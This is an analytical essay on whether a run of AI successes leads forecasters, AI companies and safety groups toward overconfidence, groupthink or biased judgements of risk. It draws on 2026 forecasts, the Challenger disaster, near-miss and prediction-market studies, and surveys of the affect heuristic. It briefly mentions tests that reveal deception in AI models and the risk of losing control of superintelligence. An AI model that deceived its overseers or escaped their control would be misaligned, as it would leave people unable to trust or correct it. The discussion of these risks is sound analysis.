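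Critics also objected that even the slow scenario included AI that could do about half of eight-hour freelance programming jobs, so anyone who expected less had no suitable option. A co-author of the LEAP report, who was not speaking for the institute, replied that "best match" covers slower progress too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The dispute affects only one question, not the time-horizon forecasts.

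### A forecast that lasted six weeks

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are a good case for studying momentum because she published, revised and then scored them. On January 14, 2026, the longest 50% time horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes. It had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied just under 20 hours by December. According to Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecast 24 hours to allow for a recent acceleration, with an 80th percentile of around 40 hours.

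In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra considered the forecast much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She knew the estimate was noisy, but Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives other reasons for the change. The model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and AI agents had built a web browser and other large programs that would take people weeks or months.

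By November, the best models could reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. If that is roughly their 50% horizon, Cotra's January median of 24 hours was too low, but 40 hours is at the top of the January range and well short of the revised guess. The comparison is rough because METR now uses different tasks and the year isn't quite over. It looks as though Cotra was right to revise upwards but went too far, much as the survey respondents did after o3.

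Cotra had also named ten feats, five with about an 80% chance of happening in 2026 and five with about 20%. With good calibration, four of the first five and one of the second would happen. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives the position in mid-August:

- **The likelier five.** AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad, and had probably made a simple visual novel. Cotra was unsure whether it could organise a child's birthday party. A coherent four-minute film seemed close.
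- **The less likely five.** AI was far from organising a wedding. It had not mastered a complex new card game, made a festival-quality film or produced an outstanding long game. It had found proofs worthy of a top mathematics journal, but perhaps could not write them up well enough.

That is close to good calibration with more than four months left. Cotra judges that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video about on schedule. Two AI models helped with the scoring, and they scored the birthday party differently. Cotra notes that feats that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI.

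The January forecasts included a score of about 80% on FrontierMath's three easier tiers. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 98% on the hardest tier, although Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in the meantime, which raised scores.

### What company leaders predicted

The people who run AI companies have the most reason to exaggerate, and several of their dated predictions have failed. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would soon be writing 90% of code. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that tracks prominent predictions, gives this one a deadline of 2025 and marks it as missed. It also marks as missed Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Of the five predictions the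 site had settled by September 2026, only the one about Olympiad gold had come true.

This is a poor sample for judging the leaders' accuracy. The site collects the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, and one of the four misses was a claim about radiologists by Geoffrey Hinton, a scientist rather than a company leader. Marking predictions only as hits or misses also treats an event that comes a few months late the same as one that never happens. Some predictions are hard to grade. Whether AI writes 90% of code depends on whose code is counted, and "joining the workforce" could mean many things.

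How late predictions came true is a better measure, and company leaders did fairly well on it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic. Advances the leaders expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, and found that even the forecasts in that argument had been too slow. This is one writer's assessment, and the results depend heavily on which predictions are chosen, but the order of the groups matches the 2022 tournament, where experts also came closer than superforecasters on AI.

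In the boldest prediction from an AI company, Anthropic has said that it expects "powerful AI", roughly a system as able as the best human experts in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made this prediction precise enough to check and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. Redwood credits Anthropic for making a prediction, but wishes the company had also predicted what should happen along the way, so that others could judge the forecast before its deadline.

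## Does repeated success lead to overconfidence or groupthink?

Anthropic's forecast for early 2027 could be based on good evidence, or on the mood of people who have watched their own models pass one test after another. Readers can't tell which from a forecasting record, because it shows how wrong people were but not why. Success can mislead people in several well-known ways, some of which affect individuals and some only groups. Most of the research on these effects comes from outside AI.

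### Counting one success five times

Suppose a researcher sees a 20% chance that AI will be able to do her job within three years. Models then saturate five benchmarks in a row, and she judges each success to be twice as likely if AI is on course to do her job as if it isn't. To find out how far her belief should move, she turns the probability into odds and doubles them for each success:

odds = 0.2 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.25

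0.25 × 2⁵ = 8

Odds of 8 to 1 are a probability of 8/9, or 89%.

That is correct only if the successes are independent, meaning that if she knew whether AI was on course, the first four would not help her predict the fifth. If one new training method raised all five scores, the last four add no information, so she should double the odds only once, to 0.5, which is a probability of 33%. A researcher who arrives at 89% in that situation shows a momentum effect, which can result from counting the same evidence five times, even without vanity or enthusiasm.

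Results on different benchmarks usually provide partly overlapping evidence. Ho and colleagues could describe each model's results on many benchmarks fairly well with a single number, because scores on different tests tend to rise together. Five saturated benchmarks therefore provide much less evidence than five independent results would. News makes the evidence even harder to count, because a researcher may hear about the same result from the company's announcement, a newsletter and a colleague.

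The opposite mistake can be just as large. If the five successes are independent and she dismisses four of them as repeats of the first, she ends up at 33% when she should be at 89%. Either mistake puts her odds off by a factor of 16. Forecasters of benchmark scores have more often erred by guessing too low.

### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who has interviewed most of the big AI companies' chief executives, publicly changed his mind about AI progress in November 2026 and explained why. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He had also argued for a year and a half that models were less productive because they lacked basic learning abilities. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months,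 and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Some of his evidence overlaps. Patel cites three measures of how much AI already speeds up AI research:

- At OpenAI, the heaviest 10% of users among researchers went from about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 in one summer.
- Anthropic estimated that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.
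- METR concluded, after three months inside Anthropic, that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up.

The OpenAI figure measures how much researchers use AI, not how much they gain from it. The other two findings both concern Anthropic. METR's is the strongest evidence because it comes from outside the company and concerns results, but the three together are weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

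Progress in mathematics did more to change Patel's mind. He says that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours, and hundreds of other results followed. If Patel had treated each theorem as new evidence that AI would soon surpass experts in every field, he would have repeatedly double counted the evidence.

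Patel uses mathematics as a preview of AI research because, he argues, researchers can easily check progress in both. In AI research, they can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel adds that AI companies need theory less than mathematicians do, because they will use any method that makes training more efficient, whether or not they understand it. The theorems therefore count as roughly one piece of evidence, and his argument depends mostly on the analogy between mathematics and AI research.

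One of the analogy's critics, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work lies in finding a measure that models can't game. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replied that real advances show up on many measures at once. The transformer, for example, the design behind today's language models, was developed to improve translation but also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. He also cited a study he had paid for, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training since 2019 than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and generating synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can do without experts from other fields.

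This answers part of the objection. But in all these examples, people chose what to measure and noticed when a number was misleading, so the examples don't show that AI can do either. OpenAI's agents also failed at most of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, a much worse record than they have in mathematics.

Patel gave no probabilities, but to take plausible figures, going from a 20% to a 70% chance of superintelligence by 2030 would require evidence that multiplies the odds by about nine. The results in mathematics, METR's measurement and the record of forecasts that were too low might justify an update that large, but only someone who accepts the analogy would make a larger one. Others who follow the field closely still disagree. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion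 will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Patel was right to revise his view, but his dates are much less certain than the successes he bases them on.

He also hears claims that outsiders can't check. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes him describing an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months and claimed to have inside information but wouldn't say what it was. If several employees tell him the same thing because they have all seen the same unreleased model, their reports amount to one piece of evidence, and he can't find out that they share a source.

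### When survived danger looks like safety

A run of successes can also make people underrate a danger. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of a booster rocket. Engineers had found damaged seals after several earlier flights, all of which had landed safely.

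The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reports that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

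The shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss, but this hardly helped to decide between the estimates. If the risk was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights was

0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79

and if it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was almost 1. The clean record therefore favoured the managers' figure by a factor of less than 1.3. Over its whole life the programme flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68.

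The damaged seals were much better evidence, and they suggested danger. On one flight, gas had eroded a seal to a depth of a third of its radius. An experiment had shown that a seal failed only when cut to a depth of one radius, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge hasn't collapsed, but its designers expected no crack, so they no longer know how much margin they have. The seals weren't supposed to erode either, and nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight.

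Feynman found that standards had slipped in the main engines too. The original rule for certifying an engine part required two samples to run for twice the certified time without failing. When turbine blades started cracking, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, even though inspectors had already found a crack at that point. It then argued that only a complete break counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman also saw high-quality engineering and real attention to faults in the engines, so the slip in standards is more instructive than if the engineers had simply been careless.

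The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this process the normalisation of deviance. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she describes how engineers and managers found an unexpected flaw, analysed it, judged it acceptable and flew again. Each safe return made the flaw seem more normal, so a slightly worse case seemed only a small step beyond what they had already accepted. Most of those involved followed the rules. Feynman had suspected managers of exaggerating the shuttle's reliability, perhaps even to themselves, but Vaughan's explanation does not depend on anyone being dishonest.

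### The near-miss experiments

Schedules and budgets were also pushing NASA toward complacency, so a historical case can't show that the safe landings caused it. Experiments can isolate the effect of past outcomes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, failure or a near miss, in which only luck prevented failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from those of the manager who failed.

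Dillon and Tinsley then had people make risky decisions themselves. In one experiment, everyone saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

Surviving a danger is some evidence that the danger is small, which could justify their choice. But Dillon and Tinsley conclude that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If so, asking for probabilities won't always reveal the problem, because an engineer could keep writing "5%" in every report while taking less and less care.

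In a 2011 study by Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, which Newswise summarises, people who had escaped flood damage by luck bought less flood insurance than people without that experience, and some bought none. Those who had escaped an earlier disaster by chance were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane. Both results held for experts in risk analysis and natural disasters as well as for the general public. A later paper, *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), attributed part of the effect to optimism. A harmless near miss made participants more optimistic in general but did not change their appetite for risk.

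A near miss can also make people more careful. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen took more risks afterwards, while those who saw the same event as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The settings studied included hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. An organisation can only learn from the near misses it notices, and whether it notices them depends on its culture. Peter Madsen studied two decades of problems on uncrewed NASA flights. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) reports that near misses were less likely to be recorded when NASA put less emphasis on safety.

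AI companies face the same temptation whenever they release a model and nothing terrible happens. If every release carried a 5% risk of catastrophe, ten in a row would still pass without one about 60% of the time:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The space shuttle was roughly the same machine on every flight, but each new AI model is usually more capable than the last, so past releases are even weaker evidence about the next one than past flights were. A release that leads to no harm counts in favour of a company's safeguards if they prevented the harm, but it is almost no evidence about them if the model was too weak to do damage or nobody tried to misuse it.

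### Janis's theory of groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis proposed the theory of groupthink in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), after studying foreign-policy disasters such as the failed 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. In his account, the main condition for groupthink is a close-knit group. The danger grows if the group has little contact with outsiders, if its leader pushes a favourite option, if it has no set procedure for weighing alternatives, or if its members have similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress adds to the danger, especially after recent failures or when members see little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's.

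Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable and assume the group is morally right. They explain away warnings and hold crude views of their opponents. Doubters censor themselves, so everyone seems to agree, and members pressure anyone who still objects. Some become "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information.

Janis lists recent failure, but not recent success, among the conditions for groupthink. A series of successes could well make a group feel invulnerable, but the claim that benchmark successes cause groupthink adds to his theory.

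The theory has held up only in part. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, found little support for the full model and noted that most of the favourable evidence came from looking back at famous disasters. If researchers study only bad decisions, they can't tell whether good ones had the same symptoms. Tetlock and colleagues (1992) compared historical accounts of decisions that Janis had classed as good and bad. They found that faulty procedures and organisation predicted pressure to agree, but group closeness and stress did not. In a laboratory test by Flowers (1977), teams whose leaders encouraged discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but the closeness of the team made no difference.

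Baron (2005), in *So Right It's Wrong*, argued that self-censorship and pressure to agree are common even in ordinary groups that meet few of Janis's conditions for groupthink. If so, groupthink is a concern for more groups, but finding a few of its symptoms at a company doesn't mean that the company's decisions are bad. A tight-knit staff is also a weak warning sign. It is more useful to ask whether leaders invite objections and listen to outsiders.

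### Google's prediction markets

Janis had to work from memoirs and official records. Google produced much better data by letting employees bet on questions such as when a product would launch. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) analysed two and a half years of these bets, which employees made in an internal currency they could exchange for raffle tickets or prizes.

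ITBusiness.ca's *Google searches for way to improve business decisions* reports that traders overpriced outcomes that were good for Google, so those who bet on bad ones could make large profits. New employees tended to be optimistic. The optimistic bias was also significantly stronger on days when Google's share price rose, even when the rise was unrelated to the event being bet on.

That last result is the closest thing to a measured momentum effect inside a technology company. A one-day rise in the share price raised expectations about unrelated events among people with inside knowledge and a reason to bet accurately. But such a rise is a small stimulus compared with a year of AI breakthroughs, and the finding doesn't show whether these effects accumulate or fade within a day.

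Several things could explain new employees' optimism. People who believe in a company are more likely to join it, and new employees may not yet have seen its projects slip. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) points out that employees may also keep bad news about the company to themselves, which would make market prices too optimistic even if every trader were well calibrated. The bias also seems to occur outside companies, since *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reports that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals.

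The researchers also found that employees who sat within a few feet of each other tended to make the same trades at the same time. Sitting close together was the best predictor of matching trades that they found. They used records of office moves to check whether like-minded people had simply chosen to sit together (Google, 2008). The correlation began shortly after people became neighbours, so proximity probably caused it.

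This is double counting in a group. If n people's errors have an average correlation of r, their combined judgement is worth only as much as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent people. Ten colleagues with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8. Adding more colleagues from the same corridor barely helps, because the figure can never exceed 2.

Shared judgements can still be sound, since neighbours may pass on accurate information. The traders were also anonymous to one another, so they had little reason to agree just to avoid conflict. The seating result shows how opinions spread, but it isn't evidence of groupthink in Janis's sense.

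Despite these biases, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2010) found in *Corporate prediction markets* that markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company had up to 25% lower mean squared error than the companies' own experts. For yes-or-no questions, mean squared error is the Brier score, so a 25% improvement would lower an expert average of 0.20 to 0.15. The biases generally shrank over time as experienced traders bet against them. So people can learn to correct this kind of optimism if they find out quickly that they were wrong. That feedback comes within months when a team forecasts a launch date, but it may come too late when the forecast is about a catastrophe.

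### Inside the AI companies

Several features of AI companies could distort their judgement. They are growing, so they have many new employees, and at Google new employees were the optimists. They also attract people who already believe that AI will transform the world, and many employees own shares. When Anthropic was weeks away from offering its shares to the public in September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that the sale could value it at $2 trillion.

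Confidentiality can keep employees' doubts inside a company. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. The terms made outsiders more likely to hear praise from former employees than criticism, though they could not have directly distorted anyone's private beliefs.

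In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's value. He had reason to mention this because some people see talk of extinction as advertising, since it implies that the product is very powerful. Owning shares could therefore tempt employees to exaggerate the danger as well as to play it down.

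The reaction of Coxon's former colleagues doesn't look much like groupthink. They showed no illusion of invulnerability, even though their employer was about to sell its shares. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Fortune, 2026). Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Fortune, 2026).

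But agreeing that AI is dangerous takes little courage at Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the company most concerned about safety. Open support for views that are unpopular there, such as that the danger is exaggerated or that the company should stop building frontier models, would be a more telling sign. Hubinger also wrote, in a passage quoted by Cal Newport, that he believes Anthropic is trying its best. That may be true, but people in a group that takes its good intentions for granted would say the same, so the remark does little to show whether there is groupthink at Anthropic.

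Coxon doesn't accuse Anthropic of misjudging the danger. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he doesn't think it is cutting corners on safety now, but fears competition will eventually push even a careful company into taking greater risks. This could happen even if staff judged the risks accurately. If each company expects its rivals to go ahead regardless, all of them may take a risk that none would choose alone.

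At OpenAI, the dispute is over whether employees can speak freely. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, citing a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

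The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company with legitimate secrets can still use its secrecy rules against awkward employees. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, colleagues may now be more careful about what they say. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the matter had discouraged open disagreement on safety, but nobody has published evidence of how many people kept quiet.

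Other evidence suggests that the companies are open to bad news. OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, and Anthropic admitted weaknesses in its own safety evaluations. Anthropic also let METR's staff work inside the company for three months, and according to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI will allow at least some form of embedded outside evaluators. In September, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, its former head of alignment, to its board and safety committee. Christiano wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. Janis recommended bringing in outside critics to counter groupthink. These measures come close to that, but the companies still decide whom they admit and what those people may see.

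There seems to be no published study of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind like the one of Google's prediction markets. Such a study would compare employees' dated forecasts with outcomes and check whether optimism rises after a successful launch. Nor has anyone published a measurement of how often employees withhold doubts about safety. The companies do survey their staff for risk reports, but they ask what a model can do, which doesn't show how good the employees' judgement is. The public evidence therefore does little to show whether overconfidence is widespread in these companies or rarer than elsewhere.

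### AI safety groups

Organisations that warn about AI share many of these features. People who take the danger seriously are more likely to join, and those who decide it is small have a reason to leave. Over time this can make the staff more worried on average, even if nobody changes anyone else's mind. Their salaries and grants depend on the danger being real, much as the price of an AI company's shares depends on its products being valuable.

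These groups can also double-count evidence. If tests reveal deception in several models that were all trained on similar data by similar methods, the results may have a single cause. Tinsley and colleagues showed that people take more precautions when they see an event as a disaster that almost happened, which is useful when the event really was a close call. But a group that describes every incident as a warning shot could overrate the danger, just as NASA underrated the danger of eroded seals by describing each one as a success.

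Agreement between safety groups and AI companies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people move between them. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, and now sits on OpenAI's board. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, previously worked at OpenAI. When a company's researchers, outside reviewers and critics all see a serious risk, they may be relying on arguments they worked out together years ago.

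Safety researchers disagree openly about what to do. Coxon and Hubinger largely agree about the danger, but one resigned and the other stayed. It is harder to test whether the field's shared belief in the danger is too strong. The worried participants in the 2022 tournament didn't change their views much, but neither did the unworried ones. Respondents to AI Digest's survey forecast benchmark results fairly accurately, which is evidence against the idea that people who fear AI also have wild expectations about next year's models. But that accuracy can't show whether their fears about the longer term are justified.

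## Do people who are enthusiastic about AI rate its risks lower?

People tend to see less danger in technologies they like. Psychologists found this in judgements about nuclear power, pesticides and food additives. If it also applies to AI, a run of benchmark successes could lower people's estimates of the risk by making them like AI more, even though a more capable model may well be more dangerous.

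### The affect heuristic

When people rate a list of technologies, they usually judge the ones they consider riskier to be less beneficial. Among technologies in use, one would expect the opposite, because societies put up with dangerous things that are useful but tend to ban those that are dangerous and useless. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, confirmed the inverse pattern in people's ratings with two different measures and linked it to their overall opinion of each technology. People who liked a technology tended to rate its benefits high and its risks low, and those who disliked it did the reverse.

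In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) offered the explanation that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology from their general feeling about it, because that is quicker than working out each separately. If so, hurrying people should make the two ratings more strongly opposed. The team asked 54 psychology students to rate 23 items, such as cars and pesticides, for risk and benefit. About half of the students had roughly five seconds per rating, and the rest had as long as they liked.

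For each item, the researchers checked whether students who saw more benefit also saw less risk. The average correlation was −0.37 with the time limit and −0.12 without it (−1 would mean perfectly opposed ratings, and 0 no relation). For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 with the limit and 0.07 without. A correlation of −0.12 is so weak that a student's rating of an item's benefit would hardly help predict their rating of its risk. The untimed result is more relevant here because people who answer surveys about AI or write risk assessments have more than five seconds. Earlier American research had found stronger correlations for some items. Finucane and colleagues thought this might be because those participants were hurrying through a long series of ratings.

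In a second experiment, just over 200 American students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about only the risks or only the benefits of each, and rated them again. After students read that the risks of nuclear power were low, their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Their average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had not discussed benefits. Individual answers often did not follow this pattern. When a text changed the rating it was meant to change, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved in the opposite direction to the prediction in 23%.

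Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 American and British adults. The table shows how the ratings that the text did not discuss changed:

| Message of the text | Other rating | Average change (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| The risks are high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| The risks are low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| The benefits are high | Risk | −0.62 |
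| The benefits are low | Risk | −0.14 |

The first three results match the prediction, but the last does not, because bad news about benefits should have raised the risk rating. Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may react more to information about risks than to information about benefits, or may sense that useless technologies are rarely very dangerous.

The result most relevant to AI is that good news about benefits made people see less risk. But a high benchmark score can suggest risks as well as benefits. In chemistry, it could mean new medicines or new poisons, and in hacking, it sounds like a threat to most people. The experiments did not include AI, so they can't show whether news of a high score would make people see more or less risk.

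They also don't show that feelings are the cause. The texts clearly changed both ratings, but participants may have read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", or given their overall opinion both times. The two ratings were slightly more opposed among people in a pleasant mood, which hints at a role for feelings, but Efendic and colleagues only measured mood and did not try to change it.

### Toxicologists and their employers

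Students rating natural gas may not be much like people who assess risks for a living. Sokolowska and Sleboda noted in *The Inverse Relation Between Risks and Benefits* (2015) that research had not clearly established how far expertise changes the pattern. Paul Slovic, who worked on the original experiments, had also surveyed toxicologists, the scientists who judge whether chemicals are harmful. The surveys compared toxicologists by employer, not by how they felt about chemicals, but an employer can give people a reason to like a technology.

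*Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, reports the answers of 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology. Those working in industry saw chemicals as more benign than their colleagues in universities and government did. When asked whether a study showing that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain that the chemical will cause cancer in humans, 22% of industry toxicologists agreed, compared with 48.9% of academics and 52.7% of government employees. Yet industry toxicologists had slightly more confidence than the others in animal tests in general, and were more doubtful only when a test found harm.

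Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, repeated the questions in Britain, where 312 of the 857 members of the British Toxicology Society replied:

| Employer | An animal's reaction reliably predicts a human's | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Government | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Universities | 36.9% | 39.3% |

Industry toxicologists again lost the most confidence when a test found harm. But the gap between industry and university toxicologists on the cancer question was only about 10 points, which could be due to chance in groups of roughly 116 and 82 people. Confidence also dropped by 15 points among government toxicologists, who had no products to defend. Doubting such results may also be reasonable. Of all respondents, 85.5% thought animal cancer studies overestimate the risk to humans, because some effects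 occur only at very high doses.

For most of the 29 hazards that the British toxicologists rated, academics were more likely than industry staff to call the risk moderate or high. The gap exceeded 15 points for six items, including prescription drugs, chemical pollution at work, suntanning, alcohol and nuclear reactors. Since few chemical or drug companies have a stake in suntanning, industry toxicologists seem to have been less worried about hazards in general, not only about the things their employers sold. Perhaps people who worry less are more willing to work in industry.

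Slovic and colleagues warn that the groups differed in other ways. Women made up 38.1% of the academics and 22.9% of the industry staff, and they saw more danger than men did in almost every hazard. This imbalance can't explain much of a 15-point gap, because to produce the whole gap, nearly every woman and almost no man would have to call the item risky. Differences in work experience are harder to rule out, since industry toxicologists had done more testing and less research than academics.

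### Expecting progress, wanting it and trusting it

Calling someone enthusiastic about AI can mean that they expect fast progress, want it, or expect it to turn out well. A person can hold any of these attitudes without the others, though people often treat them as one. A patient with an incurable disease may want faster progress than she expects. A researcher may expect superintelligence within five years but wish it would take fifty. Someone else may want his own country to move quickly because he thinks AI is dangerous and doesn't trust rival countries.

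The affect heuristic is about liking a technology, so it applies most naturally to people who want fast progress. Testing it on people who expect AI to turn out well would be partly circular, since that expectation already rules out expecting AI to kill most of humanity. Expecting fast progress is different, since many respondents to AI Digest's survey expected human-level AI by 2030 and also saw a real chance of disaster.

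Expecting rapid AI progress can be a reason to expect greater risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked its panel how likely it is that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Experts of all views wrote that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

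Suppose a forecaster accepts both figures and, for simplicity, considers only slow and rapid progress. After a run of benchmark successes, she raises her probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60%. Her estimate of the risk should then rise from

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

to

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%

If she has overreacted to the successes, she will therefore be too worried. She could become complacent only if the successes also lowered the two conditional figures, for instance by making her fonder of AI or more confident in the people who build it.

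### What AI researchers think of the benefits and risks

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey of these attitudes, conducted in June and July 2024. The team invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. AI researchers were much more positive than the public. Among the researchers, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of people in a British government survey. Fewer than 1% of the researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, while 36% of the British public thought it would not.

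Both groups most often chose the same three harms: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. If liking AI made the researchers play down its risks, they should have chosen fewer harms or different ones. The overlap is only weak evidence against the affect heuristic, because respondents ticked the harms they thought possible, which doesn't show how serious they expected each one to be.

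A survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), described by O'Donovan and colleagues, fits the affect heuristic less well. Of the 2,352 AI scientists it grouped by their views of AI's risks and benefits, 40.9% saw both as high. This was the largest group, and about twice the share among the public (21.2%). Another 20.6% of the scientists had a simply positive view of AI, and 9.5% were sceptical. If people derived both judgements from a single feeling, the positive and sceptical groups should have been the largest.

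The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows a similar pattern between groups. In the spring of 2026 it asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, and then about the chance of a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050:

| Group | Share expecting a positive effect | Median probability of a major harm event |
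|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 69.8% | 70% |
| Experts | 57.5% | 62% |
| General public | 42.0% | 35% |

The groups that were more positive about AI also thought serious harm more likely. These views are compatible, since an accident that kills 50 people would hardly outweigh decades of benefits. Many ship and aircraft accidents have killed more. People who expect AI to be used everywhere should expect both large benefits and some large accidents.

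The experts' optimism also varied by topic. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 72.7% of them expected AI to make people better at solving problems, compared with 48.6% of the public. But 68.4% expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, almost the same as the public's 66.7%. If general enthusiasm about AI explained their answers, they should have been more optimistic than the public about relationships too.

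But these are all group averages, and the opposite pattern could hold within each group, with the people who like AI most seeing the least danger. To check this, the institute would need to compare individual panellists' answers to the two questions, and its summaries do not include that comparison.

O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers on a related belief, whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. The questionnaire did not define AGI, and 51% of respondents agreed. Those who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or the control of AI as their greatest worry, though only 5% did, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. The researchers who wanted fast development were not necessarily the ones with this worry.

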